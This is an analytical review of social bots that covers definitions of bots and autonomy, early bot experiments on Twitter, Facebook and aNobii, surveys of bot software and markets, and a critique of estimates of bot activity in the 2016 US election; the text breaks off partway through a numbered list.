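# Social bots: how autonomous they are, and how claims about their influence have been tested

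## What a social bot is, and what autonomy and influence mean

A social bot is a social media account that software runs, wholly or in part, and that posts or interacts as a user would. These accounts multiplied after 2006 on Twitter, which let outside programs post through an open interface and encouraged developers to try it. Many are harmless. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) gives the example of RemindMeTweets, a now defunct account that reminded people of a post after an interval they chose. Others send spam or pose as voters. In 2010 a small network of automated accounts ran a smear campaign against a candidate in a special election in Massachusetts. Gorwa and Guilbeault observed in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) that it had become uncontroversial to say that bots manipulate voters.

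That statement claims both that software does the manipulating and that the manipulation works, and either could be true without the other. Testing either claim requires care with the words "bot", "autonomous" and "influence", which people have used to mean quite different things.

### What counts as a bot

The word "bot" is older than social media. Programmers have used it since the 1990s for web crawlers, which are programs that download web pages, for instance so that a search engine can index them. Crawlers have no profiles or followers on social networks. In network security, a bot is a computer that malware has taken over. Gorwa and Guilbeault found that scholars of social bots occasionally cite industry estimates that bots produce more than half of all web traffic, although the bots in those estimates are crawlers and similar programs. Holnburger explains in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*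 (2026) that people again confused automated web traffic with social bots in October 2026, when a graph of the Russian company Yandex's automated visits to websites circulated as proof that Russian social bots had gone quiet.

A troll account, by contrast, may involve no automation. A person runs it under a false identity, often for pay. For example, a company might hire a worker through the gig platform Fiverr to praise its products under an invented name. Gorwa and Guilbeault prefer the term "sockpuppet" for accounts that people run by hand, but this distinction is uncommon in ordinary usage. Polish speakers generally use "troll" and "bot" interchangeably, as American and British journalists did when writing about Russian accounts after the 2016 US election. Researchers have sometimes called manually operated accounts "bots" too, as Munger did in an online experiment published in 2017.

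A purchased follower is an account that a seller supplies, usually in bulk, to make a customer look popular. A singer might buy ten thousand of them before a tour. The term describes the account's purpose, and the account may be run by software or by "clickworkers", poorly paid people who like and share on request and whose human habits help them get past spam filters. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats fake followers as one kind of bot among many, and adds that a program built to catch accounts that retweet in sync would probably be useless against them.

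In a hybrid account, which some researchers call a cyborg, software does some tasks and a person does the others. A common example is a broadcaster's account that posts headlines automatically, with an editor stepping in occasionally. In the 2017 British general election, some users volunteered their own profiles for political automation, which turned their accounts into hybrids. There is no agreed threshold for how much automation makes an account a hybrid, so someone who schedules a few posts may or may not qualify.

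Published definitions of a social bot differ on whether partial automation is enough and whether the account must be intended to deceive. In a widely quoted definition, *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that produces content and interacts with people on social media while trying to imitate them and perhaps change their behavior. Yet the same article lists simple news feeds among its benign bots, although they do not imitate people. *Social Bots* (Grimme, Preuss and colleagues, 2017) explicitly includes accounts that people partly control. Its definition covers Apple's voice assistant Siri but excludes the programs that tidy Wikipedia articles, because they do not communicate with anyone. *Exploring social bots* (2024) requires an account to be "automated enough" to produce content or interact, which leaves open how much automation is enough.

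The literature is just as divided on intent. Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues (2017) reviewed 103 papers for *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* and found that 52 used the word "malicious" for certain bots or their behaviour, while 20 called useful ones "benign". They proposed separating intent from imitation because the two vary independently. For example, many spam bots are malicious but make no effort to look human, while some joke-writing bots produce very human sentences under a profile that identifies them as bots.

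These differences change how many bots a study counts. Cresci and colleagues include every account that is "totally or partially automated", so a broadcaster's automatic headline feed is a social bot under their definition. It is not one under the definitions that Holnburger describes as the usual ones, which require a bot to imitate people in order to influence opinion. Differing definitions can also distort tests of a bot detector, a program that scores how likely an account is to be automated. If the detector counts hybrids as bots and the evaluator counts them as human, every hybrid it catches is recorded as a false positive, a human account wrongly labelled a bot. The broad definition has a practical advantage because an outsider can apply it without knowing what the account's owner wants.

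Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has a rule based on deception instead. Its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy now defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as a sophisticated form of deception by a network under common control, in which false identities are central and the operators try to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier version also required that the network mainly seek to manipulate public debate. Automation is not part of either definition. The current one would not cover RemindMeTweets, although it was fully automated. It would cover twenty employees of a consultancy who each play five invented villagers opposed to a wind farm and hide the connection, even if they used no automation.

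### Autonomy, task by task

Running a social media account involves six jobs: opening it, writing its posts, timing them, choosing whom to address or follow, replying to people, and changing the plan when circumstances change. The account's autonomy depends on how many of these jobs software does without a person deciding. Two invented accounts show how easy it is to overlook that last condition. One posts tide times for a harbour. The other belongs to "Marta", a fictitious nurse. A campaigner uses her to argue about hospital funding and has a language model (an AI system that produces text) draft what she says.

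| Task | Tide account | "Marta" |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the account | Owner | Campaigner |
| Writing | Software fills in the owner's template | Model drafts, campaigner approves |
| Timing | Software follows the owner's timetable | Campaigner |
| Choosing targets | None; every follower gets the same post | Campaigner |
| Replying | None | Model drafts on the campaigner's instructions |
| Changing the plan | Owner | Campaigner |

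The tide account can run for ten years without an operator, following only the choices its owner has already made. The "Marta" account can produce a new answer to an objection nobody foresaw, but it stops posting whenever the campaigner steps away.

Existing scales of autonomy would rank the two invented accounts differently. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) discuss AI agents, which are language models connected to software so that they can carry out tasks in several steps. They define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to work without its user. This is separate from capability, so a limited agent that runs unattended may have more autonomy than a very able one that must ask before each action. Their five levels are based on the user's role, which goes from operator at the lowest level to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer.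 On this scale, the tide account would be near the top and "Marta" near the bottom. The scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) runs from a single automated task to all tasks performed without oversight, which would put the tide account at the lowest level. Both rankings are defensible, so there is good reason to ask about each task separately.

An experiment by Grimme and colleagues shows such a breakdown for real accounts. With the German television station Pro7, they built 30 fake Twitter profiles. People did the tedious work of opening the accounts and also wrote the content. Software gave each profile its own waking and sleeping hours, picked users to follow from the stream of current posts, waited about a day to see whether they followed back, and dropped those who did not. After eight days the network had about 1,350 followers, gained without human intervention. The program took less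 than two days to develop. The researchers left the writing to people because they judged that making the program write intelligent and creative posts would have taken far more effort than everything else together.

Language models have since lowered the cost of writing posts. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had models small enough to run on consumer hardware write 11,520 replies to archived Reddit threads in the voices of eight political characters. One of those models then graded all the replies, without human raters. The experiment automated writing, replying and quality control, but not opening accounts, picking targets among live users or revising a strategy after a setback. It therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that influence operations can now run "end-to-end" on such hardware.

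According to *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026), many current campaigns use AI to generate content in quantity, while human operators select, edit and deploy it. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) counts AI agents as a genuine swarm only if they respond to changing conditions and sustain a strategy together; a large output of messages is not enough. The same paper says human operators can still contribute in ways including strategic judgement, command of local languages and access to accounts.

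### From presence to influence

The influence that matters for claims about elections is a change in what people believe or do that would not have happened without the message. The process has several steps, and each needs its own evidence. Accounts have to exist, and people have to see what they post. Usually some of those people then like, reply to or share the posts, or follow the accounts. After that, opinions may change, and then behaviour.

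To establish that the accounts exist and are bots, a researcher needs ground truth, meaning accounts whose real nature is known, or a detector validated on such accounts. Platforms can check sign-in records and IP addresses. Academics mostly cannot, so they depend on detectors trained on examples labelled by people, who are not especially good at recognising bots. Errors at this stage carry into later estimates. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026), a study of support for Black Lives Matter, does not test detector cut-offs below 0.65 because each human mistaken for a bot would inflate the estimate of how many bots other users met, and so bias the estimated link between bots and later outcomes. This caution is sensible, but the title claims more than the regressions can support, since they measure only an association between exposure to bots and a change in how tightly human users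 cluster.

Even a reliable count of bots doesn't measure their reach, or how many people see their posts, because an account without followers can post a thousand times a day without anyone seeing it. Evidence of reach has to come from the platform's view counts or from records of what appeared on the screens of a sample of users. Automated accounts can inflate view counts, however. Gorwa and Guilbeault concluded in 2018 that outside researchers could neither confirm nor rule out such inflation of likes and shares, especially on a closed platform like Facebook.

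Engagement can overstate a bot's influence because some of the likes and replies may come from other bots. In the Pro7 experiment, half of the profiles were connected to one another from the start, and the bots kept retweeting, so a single message circulated repeatedly, partly through the network's own members. The two hashtags they promoted appeared briefly among Germany's top 100 but never became a significant trend. Even when the engagement comes from people, a reply can be mockery, and a share can come from someone who already held the opinion.

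Evidence that a message changed people's opinions must include a counterfactual, an estimate of what the same people would have thought without the message. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin (2026) make this the centre of their argument about digital influence in *Maps Without Destinations?*. They write that a person may see a message without processing it, process it without believing it, and believe it without acting on it. Surveys before and after a campaign do not provide the counterfactual, because opinions change for many other reasons, and the people who encounter political bots most often may be those who follow politics most closely. A randomised experiment deals with both difficulties. Without one, a study needs a comparison with unexposed people who were similar beforehand.

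Langlois-Berthelot and Janin cite two studies of political messages, neither about bots, which together suggest that the number of people who see a message is not a safe guide to whether it affects them. A 2018 analysis by Kalla and Broockman, which included 49 field experiments, estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect close to zero on candidate choice in US general elections. A 2012 study of 61 million Facebook users by Bond and colleagues found that social messages did affect voting, particularly through friends and friends of friends.

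Claims about behaviour also need separate evidence, such as turnout records, purchases or attendance, and a comparison. Behaviour can change without anyone being persuaded. Ferrara and colleagues describe a bot campaign that created the appearance of lively discussion about a technology company called Cynk. They say automatic trading programs picked this up, and the company's market value rose 200-fold to 5 billion dollars. If that is right, the bots moved a market through other software. But the article cites a news report for this, and the price may have risen after the posts for other reasons.

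Practical measures often cover only the lower steps. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* (2020), by the investigator Ben Nimmo, sorts influence operations (organised and usually covert efforts to change what people believe or do) into six categories according to how far they spread. Category One operations stay within one community on one platform. Those in Category Four reach the mainstream media, those in Category Five get help from celebrities or politicians, and those in Category Six trigger a policy response or other concrete action, or contain a call for violence. Investigators can apply the scale quickly from public evidence, and Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents it as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour. The scale therefore mostly records spread. It may also underrate operations that don't seek a large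 audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits campaigns that aim to go viral and fits poorly where fake personas build relationships or settle into a community.

Terminology is a further problem, because the frameworks compared in EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* use different names for impact, including "effect" and "effectiveness". Carnegie Endowment's *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* describes the empirical research on the upper steps, where operations alter beliefs, votes or violence, as "limited and scattered". Cresci and colleagues report a similar gap for social bots, where researchers have concentrated on finding bots and describing what they do, and have left their effect on people largely unmeasured.

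## Early experiments and a survey of bot software, 2011 to 2020

Much of the belief that bots can persuade people goes back to a few experiments that researchers and hobbyists ran around 2011. People accepted fake accounts as friends, wrote to them and sometimes did what they suggested. The programs behind the accounts were very simple. Researchers later searched online markets and public code for more capable programs and found almost none.

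### Bots among cat lovers, Facebook friends and readers

In January 2011 the Web Ecology Project, a group of technologists led by Tim Hwang, had three teams compete to build bots that would attract the attention of 500 Twitter users. Hwang told the radio programme On the Media that the organisers chose these users by starting with a hundred people who loved talking about cats, then adding some of their friends and friends of friends. None of the 500 knew about the contest. Each team had two weeks to write its software and two weeks to run it. According to *When social bots attack* (Wagner, Mitter and colleagues, 2012), the bots had to run without human involvement, except that teams could change their code on the eighth day. A bot earned one point for each target who followed it and three points each time a target replied to it, mentioned it or retweeted it.

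The winner was "James M. Titus", supposedly a 24-year-old cat enthusiast from New Zealand. Its two builders describe it in *Socialbots*, a 2012 article by Hwang, Pearce and Nanis with several guest contributors. The program followed all 500 targets, posted cat photos collected from Flickr and, every couple of hours, tweeted a rant or a note about its day from a list the team had written in advance. In the second week it also sent the targets random questions. If someone answered, it waited a while and then sent a randomly chosen stock phrase, such as "lolariffic" or "sweet as". The reply did not depend on what the person had written, yet some exchanges went on for half a dozen messages. A rival team set up an account called @botcops to warn the targets that James was a bot. James gained more points from this than it lost, because people wrote to ask whether it was true. Hwang said James's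 vague answers reassured them that a person was behind the account.

The last-placed bot, "Sarah Balham", was more lifelike. It was inactive at night, and every morning the program picked one of 20 scripted days for it to follow. It gained more followers among the targets than James did (119 against 107), but it could reply to people only to thank them for retweets, and it drew 17 responses against James's 198. Responses earned James 594 of his 701 points, so the contest mostly rewarded bots for pestering people.

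*What Losing a Socialbots Competition Taught Me About Humans & Social Networking* (2011), an account of the contest by Sarah's programmer, estimates that more than 80 of the 500 targets were themselves automated. Wagner and colleagues counted 202 targets who interacted with at least one bot, but excluded from their analysis everyone who had responded before the seventh day. Of the 202, 87 first interacted with a bot on the second day, possibly because their accounts followed back automatically.

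Retellings of the experiment left out these cautions. *Retweeting Robots*, an episode of Harvard's Radio Berkman podcast, said that the bots "actually WORKED" and that charities, shops and the military could all use artificial intelligence to infiltrate social networks. The bot James contained little or no artificial intelligence. Hwang imagined swarms of bots changing how 100,000 people connect, for better or worse. Hwang and colleagues suggested that bots might heal rifts between groups, encourage voting and counter false rumours, or do the opposite. Their best evidence was the most favourable test, in which a bot more than tripled the rate at which people in a group formed new connections. That result came from a company that Hwang and Pearce had gone on to run, which was developing the technology.

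In a larger experiment on Facebook that same spring, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues ran 102 fake profiles for eight weeks, all controlled by one central program. They describe it in *The Socialbot Network*, published that December. The program first made the profiles befriend one another, so that none of them looked friendless. They then sent friend requests to about 5,000 users chosen at random, and later to the friends of anyone who accepted. Of the random users, 19% accepted, compared with about 55% of the second group. Overall, users accepted 3,055 of 8,570 requests, or 36%. The success rate of "up to 80%" in the paper's abstract applies only to users who already had many friends in common with the bot.

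Each profile either lay dormant or posted a random quotation from a website as a status update. The researchers had written software to open the accounts, but they did it by hand to avoid paying a business to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. The status updates and mutual friendships seem to have helped the profiles avoid being blocked. In a pilot without them, Facebook blocked 93% of 15 profiles. In the main experiment it blocked 20 of the 102, and only after users had reported them as spam.

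People evidently found the profiles plausible enough to accept as friends, but none of them had a conversation with one. Among the users picked at random, those with the most friends were the most likely to accept, so some may simply have accepted everybody. The operators gained access to personal data. The share of the bots' new friends whose email addresses the software could read rose from 2% to 72%. The Register's *Army of 'socialbots' steal gigabytes of Facebook user data* (2011) reported the theft of 250 gigabytes of personal information, but in the paper that figure is the network's entire inbound traffic. Boshmaf and colleagues introduce their work with warnings about propaganda, but their bots spread none, so the experiment did not test whether such accounts change opinions.

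An experiment on aNobii, a social network for book lovers, came closer to measuring influence. It began by accident, as Aiello, Deplano and colleagues (2014) explain in *People are Strange when you're a Stranger*. They had been using an account called "lajello", with an empty profile, to collect data from the site. In July 2010 aNobii began letting users see who had viewed their pages. The program running the account visited every profile it could reach about twice a month, and people started writing to it. In total, 1,263 users left it 2,435 public messages, and only one member, a well-known writer, received messages from more people. The messages almost stopped when the visits paused. Most users took the account for a person, and suspicions that it was a robot spread only late in the experiment. Some users created empty profiles to imitate it.

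One night in November 2011, the researchers had lajello send about 3,000 messages, each suggesting that the recipient add a particular person as a contact. Software had chosen some of these people because they shared contacts or tastes with the recipient, and others at random. The paper reports that 52% of users followed the suggestion, but it counts only the 361 who made any new connection in the next 36 hours. About 188 people therefore followed a suggestion, or roughly 6% of the suggestions sent. The number might have grown if the site's administrators had not then suspended the account and deleted its messages.

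Some of the 188 might have made the connection anyway, since the software was designed to pick people they were likely to befriend. The experiment had no comparison group that received no message. The random suggestions partly make up for this. They account for 11% of the successes, or about 20 people, and it is hard to see why those 20 would have added an arbitrary stranger unprompted. So lajello probably did influence a few people, although adding a contact on a book site takes little effort. Aiello and colleagues also found that users who had previously written to lajello were more receptive, which they attribute to its popularity. But those users had chosen to write to it and may have been more sociable to begin with.

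The software did a different share of the work in each experiment:

| Task | James M. Titus | Facebook profiles | lajello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the account | Team | Researchers | Researchers |
| Writing | Team, in advance | Software copies quotations | None at first; later software varies one kind of message |
| Timing | Software | Software | Software, in rounds the researchers start and stop |
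| Choosing targets | Contest organisers | Software | Software, under the researchers' rules |
| Replying | Software, with random stock phrases | None | None |
| Changing the plan | Team, on day eight | Researchers | Researchers |

Operators with political aims did not need much more than this, because bots can flood a discussion without being able to take part in it. After Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011, an unknown attacker tried to drown out political discussion on Twitter. Thomas, Grier and Paxson counted 440,793 tweets from 25,860 fake accounts, about 17 per account.

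### Why people still wrote the posts

Ferrara and colleagues linked social bots to machines that converse, opening a section headed "The rise of the machines" with Alan Turing's idea of a program that could hold a conversation and with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. Three years later, Grimme and colleagues built bots to find out which tasks software could do.

Their simplest Twitter bot takes about 30 lines of code and less than an hour to write. It monitors new tweets for chosen hashtags and replies to each with a greeting. With small changes, it could look up the weather for any city that someone mentions, or reply with the same political slogan to everyone who mentions a policy, whatever they said about it. Anyone watching would soon recognize it as a bot, because it replies instantly and at all hours.

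The 30 profiles built with the television station Pro7, described earlier, were meant to avoid those giveaways. The software added random variation to each profile's daily schedule and could favour users who followed about as many accounts as followed them. It took posts and pictures from a database. Many followers believed the profiles were real people until the researchers revealed that they were bots, and their reactions ranged from anger to amusement.

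The programs could not produce the contents of that database. Templates would have made the profiles repetitive, and the output of programs that learned to write from examples still varied too little. The chatbots of the time could answer simple questions on a narrow subject but could not sustain an open discussion. Grimme and colleagues therefore recommended hybrid accounts, with people doing the writing. They argued that this would cost less than a troll farm, where people do everything, and achieve more than a large number of simple bots. This is plausible, but the experiment did not compare hybrid accounts with either alternative. It did show that such accounts are hard to detect individually. The detection program BotOrNot estimated the probability that each account was a bot at between 37% and 60%. As a group the accounts scored above ordinary users, but no single score was high enough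 to identify a bot.

The researchers also divided social bots into simple ones, advanced ones that mimic human habits, and "intelligent" ones that would write their own material and act on their own. Assenmacher, Frischlich and colleagues (2019) note in *Openbots* that the third kind was hypothetical, because nobody had detected or published a representative example.

### What was for sale and what was free

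*Openbots* was the first version of a search for such examples. Assenmacher, Clever, Grimme and colleagues published a fuller study, *Demystifying Social Bots*, in 2020. They reviewed 206 papers and concluded that the literature described clever chatbots and tended to assume that social bots were equally clever. They then looked at what an ordinary internet user could buy and what a moderately skilled programmer could download.

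They studied the markets in the period before the German parliamentary election of 2017, when demand for political manipulation might be high. Using search terms such as "propaganda bot", "like bot" and "fake profile", they found 97 relevant English and German markets on the open web and 30 on the darknet, which requires special software to visit. They examined all 30 darknet markets and a random sample of 30 from the open web, and recorded 1,102 products.

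About half of the 1,102 products served other criminal purposes, such as spreading malware. Roughly a tenth were fake or stolen accounts, 20% offered likes or shares, and 14% offered followers or automatic following. Only 21 products, or 2%, were advertised as having any "intelligent" function. Three of these were on the darknet: two tutorials on building chatbots and a service that posted random comments on Instagram. Most of those on the open web supplied comments for Instagram or YouTube, and the two that wrote tweets were labelled as spammers. The 2% figure is slightly misleading because so many of the products had nothing to do with social bots. Among products advertised with a specific capability, about 5% were "intelligent". The product descriptions are more informative than either percentage, since none of them mentioned an account that could argue.

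The study gives no prices, but other sources show that the simple services were cheap. Boshmaf and colleagues cited a black-market price of up to $29 per bot in 2011. In June 2017, DFRLab's *Influence for Sale* (2017) found that the darknet market Hansa offered Facebook bots that would like a customer's posts and send friend requests from $5.51, and YouTube views and subscribers from $6.48. These prices are for different things, so they don't show a trend. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies influence operations, had expected to find the most advanced services on the darknet, but the social media manipulation tools it found there were no better than those on the open internet and cost significantly more.

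Assenmacher and colleagues looked for free bot software by searching the five most important code-sharing websites for the word "bot" together with the name of a social platform. They found 45,018 projects created between April 2008 and June 2019, nearly all of them on GitHub. Just over half were for Telegram, which had opened an official interface for bots in June 2015, and about a quarter were for Twitter. Free code was plentiful for platforms that let outside programs in, while paid services were more common for platforms that made this difficult, such as Instagram. Many of the projects were probably not serious efforts, since around half of those in the slightly smaller collection that *Openbots* analysed had not been updated after the day they appeared.

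There were too many programs to read all 45,018, so the researchers narrowed them down in three ways. They first inspected 30 of the most active projects, judged by a combination of number of updates, lifespan and how recent the last update was. Eleven contained bots that a user could run after changing a few lines of code, with functions such as posting, liking and following. Another 13 were code libraries for connecting to a platform, which could only be a starting point for a bot.

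They then used software to sort the English project descriptions into 20 topics based on their wording. Most of the topics concerned simple jobs like tweeting a random picture from a folder. Even the chat programs mostly relied on Markov chains, which choose each word from those that tend to follow the previous one and often produce nonsense.

Finally, they searched for terms like "machine learning" and the names of particular algorithms. Only 134 projects matched, or 0.3% of the total, and the researchers read their code:

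| What the 134 projects contained | Number |
|---|---|
| Programs for detecting bots | 23 |
| Chat programs that sent prewritten messages | 4 |
| Chat programs using small neural networks, mostly copied from tutorials | 16 |
| Chat programs built on outside frameworks | 12 |
| No code, or only generic fragments | 37 |
| Other uses, such as distributing cat pictures or detecting jokes | 42 |

The researchers judged that none of the 32 chat programs wrote convincingly. Those trained on Donald Trump's tweets or on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* could only imitate the style of their source. Only one project was advertised as an intelligent bot that could stand in for a human user, and it did little more than find interesting posts and amplify them. The survey found plenty of modules for automating an account but no working program that could produce its own arguments and defend them in a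 discussion.

### What such a survey would miss

Assenmacher and colleagues consider three explanations for the gap. Intelligent bots might be too expensive to give away, but then someone should have been selling them. Developers might be hiding them, which the researchers consider plausible for secret services but not for people who want to sell or share software. They favour the third explanation, that the techniques were too advanced for the people who use bots, who could hire humans to run fake accounts for less. They also suggest that manipulators may not have needed intelligent bots because simple amplification was enough.

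The second explanation deserves more weight than the paper gives it. A state agency has no reason to advertise its tools or upload them to GitHub under the label "Twitter bot", and a consultancy that builds software for one client has little reason to do so. The survey would also miss sales arranged by word of mouth. The market search covered only English and German, although Russia was the leading country of origin for Telegram bot code. The survey is therefore good evidence of what the public could obtain, but much weaker evidence of what existed. Its data cannot establish the paper's later claim that the effort of building intelligent bots is "infeasible, today".

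That conclusion has some independent support, though, because even the best-funded companies were publicly struggling to build reliable chatbots. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, and users soon taught it to make racist remarks. According to the paper, companies then restricted what their chatbots could discuss. An intelligence service with a reliable automated debater in 2017 would have been well ahead of Microsoft. That is possible, but anyone who claims it happened needs direct evidence, such as the software itself or testimony from its operators. A flood of similar posts would not be enough, because the cheap tools in the survey could produce one.

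The paper warns that even simple tools may cause "substantial harm" if someone uses them on a large scale. In support, it cites a computer simulation of how people fall silent when they believe they are in the minority. The simulation shows how a few bots could tip a debate if people behave as the model assumes, but it does not measure the effect of bots on real debates.

The finding about software is also dated. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, was already known at the time of the survey, but none of the 134 projects used it. Language models have since removed the obstacle that made Grimme and colleagues rely on human writers, because they can vary their posts and respond to what somebody has said. Euronews (2025) reported the observation that bots can now adapt their messages to appear more human. The comparison with hired labour has changed too,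 since an additional reply from a model costs very little. A survey of code could not show whether operators have used these abilities, or with what effect.

Bots that write better still need accounts. Most platforms ask for a phone number, and a trade has developed in supplying them. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index that tracks the daily price of verifying a fake account by text message on more than 500 platforms. Euronews reports average prices from the index of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the United Kingdom, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where stricter rules on SIM cards raise the cost. At those rates, verifying 102 profiles, the number used in the Facebook experiment, would cost about $10 in the United Kingdom and about $500 in Japan.

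## The claim that bots distorted the 2016 US election

Social bots became widely known as a threat to democracy during the 2016 US presidential election, when publicly available bot software could do little more than post, follow and retweet. Much of the alarm goes back to an article published that November, *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, in which Bessi and Ferrara (2016) estimated that about 400,000 bots had joined the Twitter debate about the election and produced roughly a fifth of it.

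Later accounts expressed more confidence than the article did. A press release from the USC Viterbi School of Engineering, at the researchers' own university, presented the numbers as findings and described the bots as having "the express purpose of distorting the online discussion", although Bessi and Ferrara had written that they could not determine who ran the accounts. Ferrara warned in UIC Today's *UIC journal shows ‘bots’ sway political discourse, could impact election* that bots could threaten the integrity of the election. By the run-up to the 2020 election, the review article *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* treated it as known that bots had "played a central role" in spreading disinformation in 2016, "possibly contributing to Trump's victory".

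### How 7,183 accounts became 400,000

Bessi and Ferrara collected tweets containing any of 23 search terms, such as #neverhillary and #imwithher, in three periods between 16 September and 21 October 2016. This gave them 20.7 million tweets from nearly 2.8 million accounts. They used BotOrNot, a detector later renamed Botometer, to find the bots. Twitter limited how much data outsiders could request, so they scored only the 50,000 most active accounts, which were about 2% of the accounts but had written about 60% of the tweets.

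Any account with a score above 0.5 counted as a bot. By this measure, 7,183 accounts were classified as bots and 40,163 as humans. The other 2,654 were too close to the cut-off or no longer available. The bots had written 2.33 million tweets.

To get from there to the published totals, Bessi and Ferrara assumed that the remaining 2.7 million accounts contained bots in about the same proportions:

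- 7,183 is 14.4% of 50,000 accounts, and 14.4% of 2.78 million accounts is about 400,000.
- 2.33 million is 18.5% of the 12.6 million tweets by the scored accounts, and 18.5% of 20.7 million tweets is about 3.8 million.

This assumption is doubtful, because the accounts without scores behaved very differently from those with scores. They posted an average of three election tweets each in about 30 days of collection. The 393,000 or so bots supposedly among them would have written the remaining 1.5 million bot tweets, or fewer than four each, but Bessi and Ferrara list "incessant activity" among the marks of a bot. The study contains no evidence of many quiet bots, though they may well have existed. The bots it identified wrote 11% of the tweets collected. For the first week, before the debates, Bessi and Ferrara themselves put the bots' share at about 10%.

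The 7,183 accounts labelled as bots were not much more active than the heavy users labelled human, averaging about 11 election tweets a day compared with nearly 9.

Nobody observed the software behind these accounts, so it is unclear how much of the posting it did. The simple free programs described earlier could have produced the examples in the article. It reprints 13 tweets by supposed bots, ten of which are retweets. Another supposed bot, @PatDollard, is the account of a conservative filmmaker of that name. He may have automated some of his posting, but he was a real person campaigning under his own name.

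### Similar percentages, different accounts

Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley (2016), of the University of Oxford's Project on Computational Propaganda, used a posting threshold instead of a bot detector. *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election* counted an account as highly automated if it posted at least 50 times a day on election hashtags, which meant at least 450 times between 1 and 9 November. Only 4,160 of 3.7 million accounts met this threshold, but they wrote 17.9% of the tweets. By the end of the campaign, they posted about five pro-Trump tweets for every pro-Clinton one.

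The 20 busiest accounts averaged more than 1,300 tweets a day, which would be very hard to do by hand. But Kollanyi and colleagues acknowledge that extremely active people might reach the threshold of 50 a day by retweeting what they see, and that the threshold misses bots that post only occasionally. They were less careful in writing that programmers "disabled" their accounts after Election Day. Their data end on 9 November, the day after the vote, so the claim is based on a single day's fall in traffic, when human campaigners also had less reason to post.

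The Oxford figure of 18% and Bessi and Ferrara's 19% describe different sets of accounts, so one does not independently confirm the other. The average bot in Bessi and Ferrara's data posted 11 tweets a day, far below the Oxford threshold.

The economists Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2021) made a third count in *Social media, sentiment and public opinions*. They looked for four warning signs: about ten tweets in a day, five tweets between midnight and six in the morning, the same text three times in a day, and unusually heavy posting by a new account. They classed an account as a bot if it showed any of these signs on more than half of its days in the sample.

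| Study | Period in 2016 | What counted as a bot | Share of accounts | Share of tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bessi and Ferrara | 16 September to 21 October, with gaps | Detector score above 0.5, extrapolated from the most active accounts | About 15% | About 19% |
| Kollanyi and colleagues | 1 to 9 November | At least 50 election tweets a day | 0.1% | 18% |
| Gorodnichenko and colleagues | 8 October to 8 December | Any of four warning signs on most days | 0.2% | 8% |

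The periods and search terms differ, which explains some of the variation, but hardly a hundredfold difference in the share of accounts. Gorodnichenko and colleagues checked their rules against Botometer on their Brexit tweets and report that the two methods agreed on 90% of accounts. This is weaker support for the rules than it seems, because they labelled only about one account in 400 a bot, and the two methods disagreed on about 40 times that many. Better evidence for the rules is that half of their bots had since disappeared from Twitter or lost their accounts, compared with about 20% of the accounts they classed as human.

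The best-known figure for Twitter as a whole has similar problems. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, estimated that between 9% and 15% of active accounts were bots. They examined about 14 million accounts with English-language profiles that had posted at least 90 tweets in the three months from October 2015. Their sample therefore excluded people who used Twitter mainly to read and people who posted in other languages.

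The range from 9% to 15% comes from training the detector on different examples, not from a margin of error. Varol and colleagues got 9% by training it on an older collection of bots that other researchers had caught with decoy accounts, and 15% by training it on newer accounts that they and four volunteers had judged by eye. The judges had examples but no precise instructions, and any two of them agreed about 75% of the time. The detector trained on the older collection matched their judgement on an estimated 86% of accounts in the full sample, and the 14% it didn't match is about as large as the share of bots the study set out to measure.

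Varol and colleagues acknowledged that such estimates depend heavily on how one defines a bot and how sophisticated the bots are, and that even 15% might be too low if some bots had fooled the judges. Later papers left out most of these qualifications. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* gives 15%, the top of the range, as the average. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) combines the estimate with others to arrive at 12.5% of all Twitter accounts, although the underlying studies did not count the same thing. In *TRACE-Bot* (April 2026), Wang, Lin and colleagues still wrote in the present tense that 9% to 15% of active accounts have bot-like characteristics. They mentioned neither the restriction to English nor the date of the data, which were by then ten years old.

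### From tweets to votes

To find out whether the bots had influence, Bessi and Ferrara looked at how people responded to them. People replied to other people about ten times as often as they replied to bots, so few real conversations with bots can have taken place. However, they retweeted bots about as readily as they retweeted one another. The retweets are evidence that people engaged with the bots' posts, but not that the posts changed their opinions.

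Bessi and Ferrara also examined the bots' position in the network of retweets. The share of bots rose from about 3% at the edge of this network to over 12% in its most densely connected parts. They took this as a sign of growing influence. But the share of accounts labelled human rose as well, because the dense parts consist of active accounts, which the detector could classify more easily. And 12% is no more than the bots' share of the 50,000 accounts they scored.

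In May 2018, Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera took the argument all the way to the ballot box in a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research. They calculated that bots could account for 1.76 percentage points of the Leave vote in the Brexit referendum and 3.23 points of the vote in the US election. Mother Jones' *What Effect Do Twitter Bots Have on Elections?* (2018) went through the calculation, and the later journal version explains the statistics behind the first step:

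1. Count the tweets by people and by bots on each side in every ten-minute interval, and estimate how much more people tweet after a burst of bot activity. The model allows for traffic over the previous four hours, the hour of the week and the day of the campaign.
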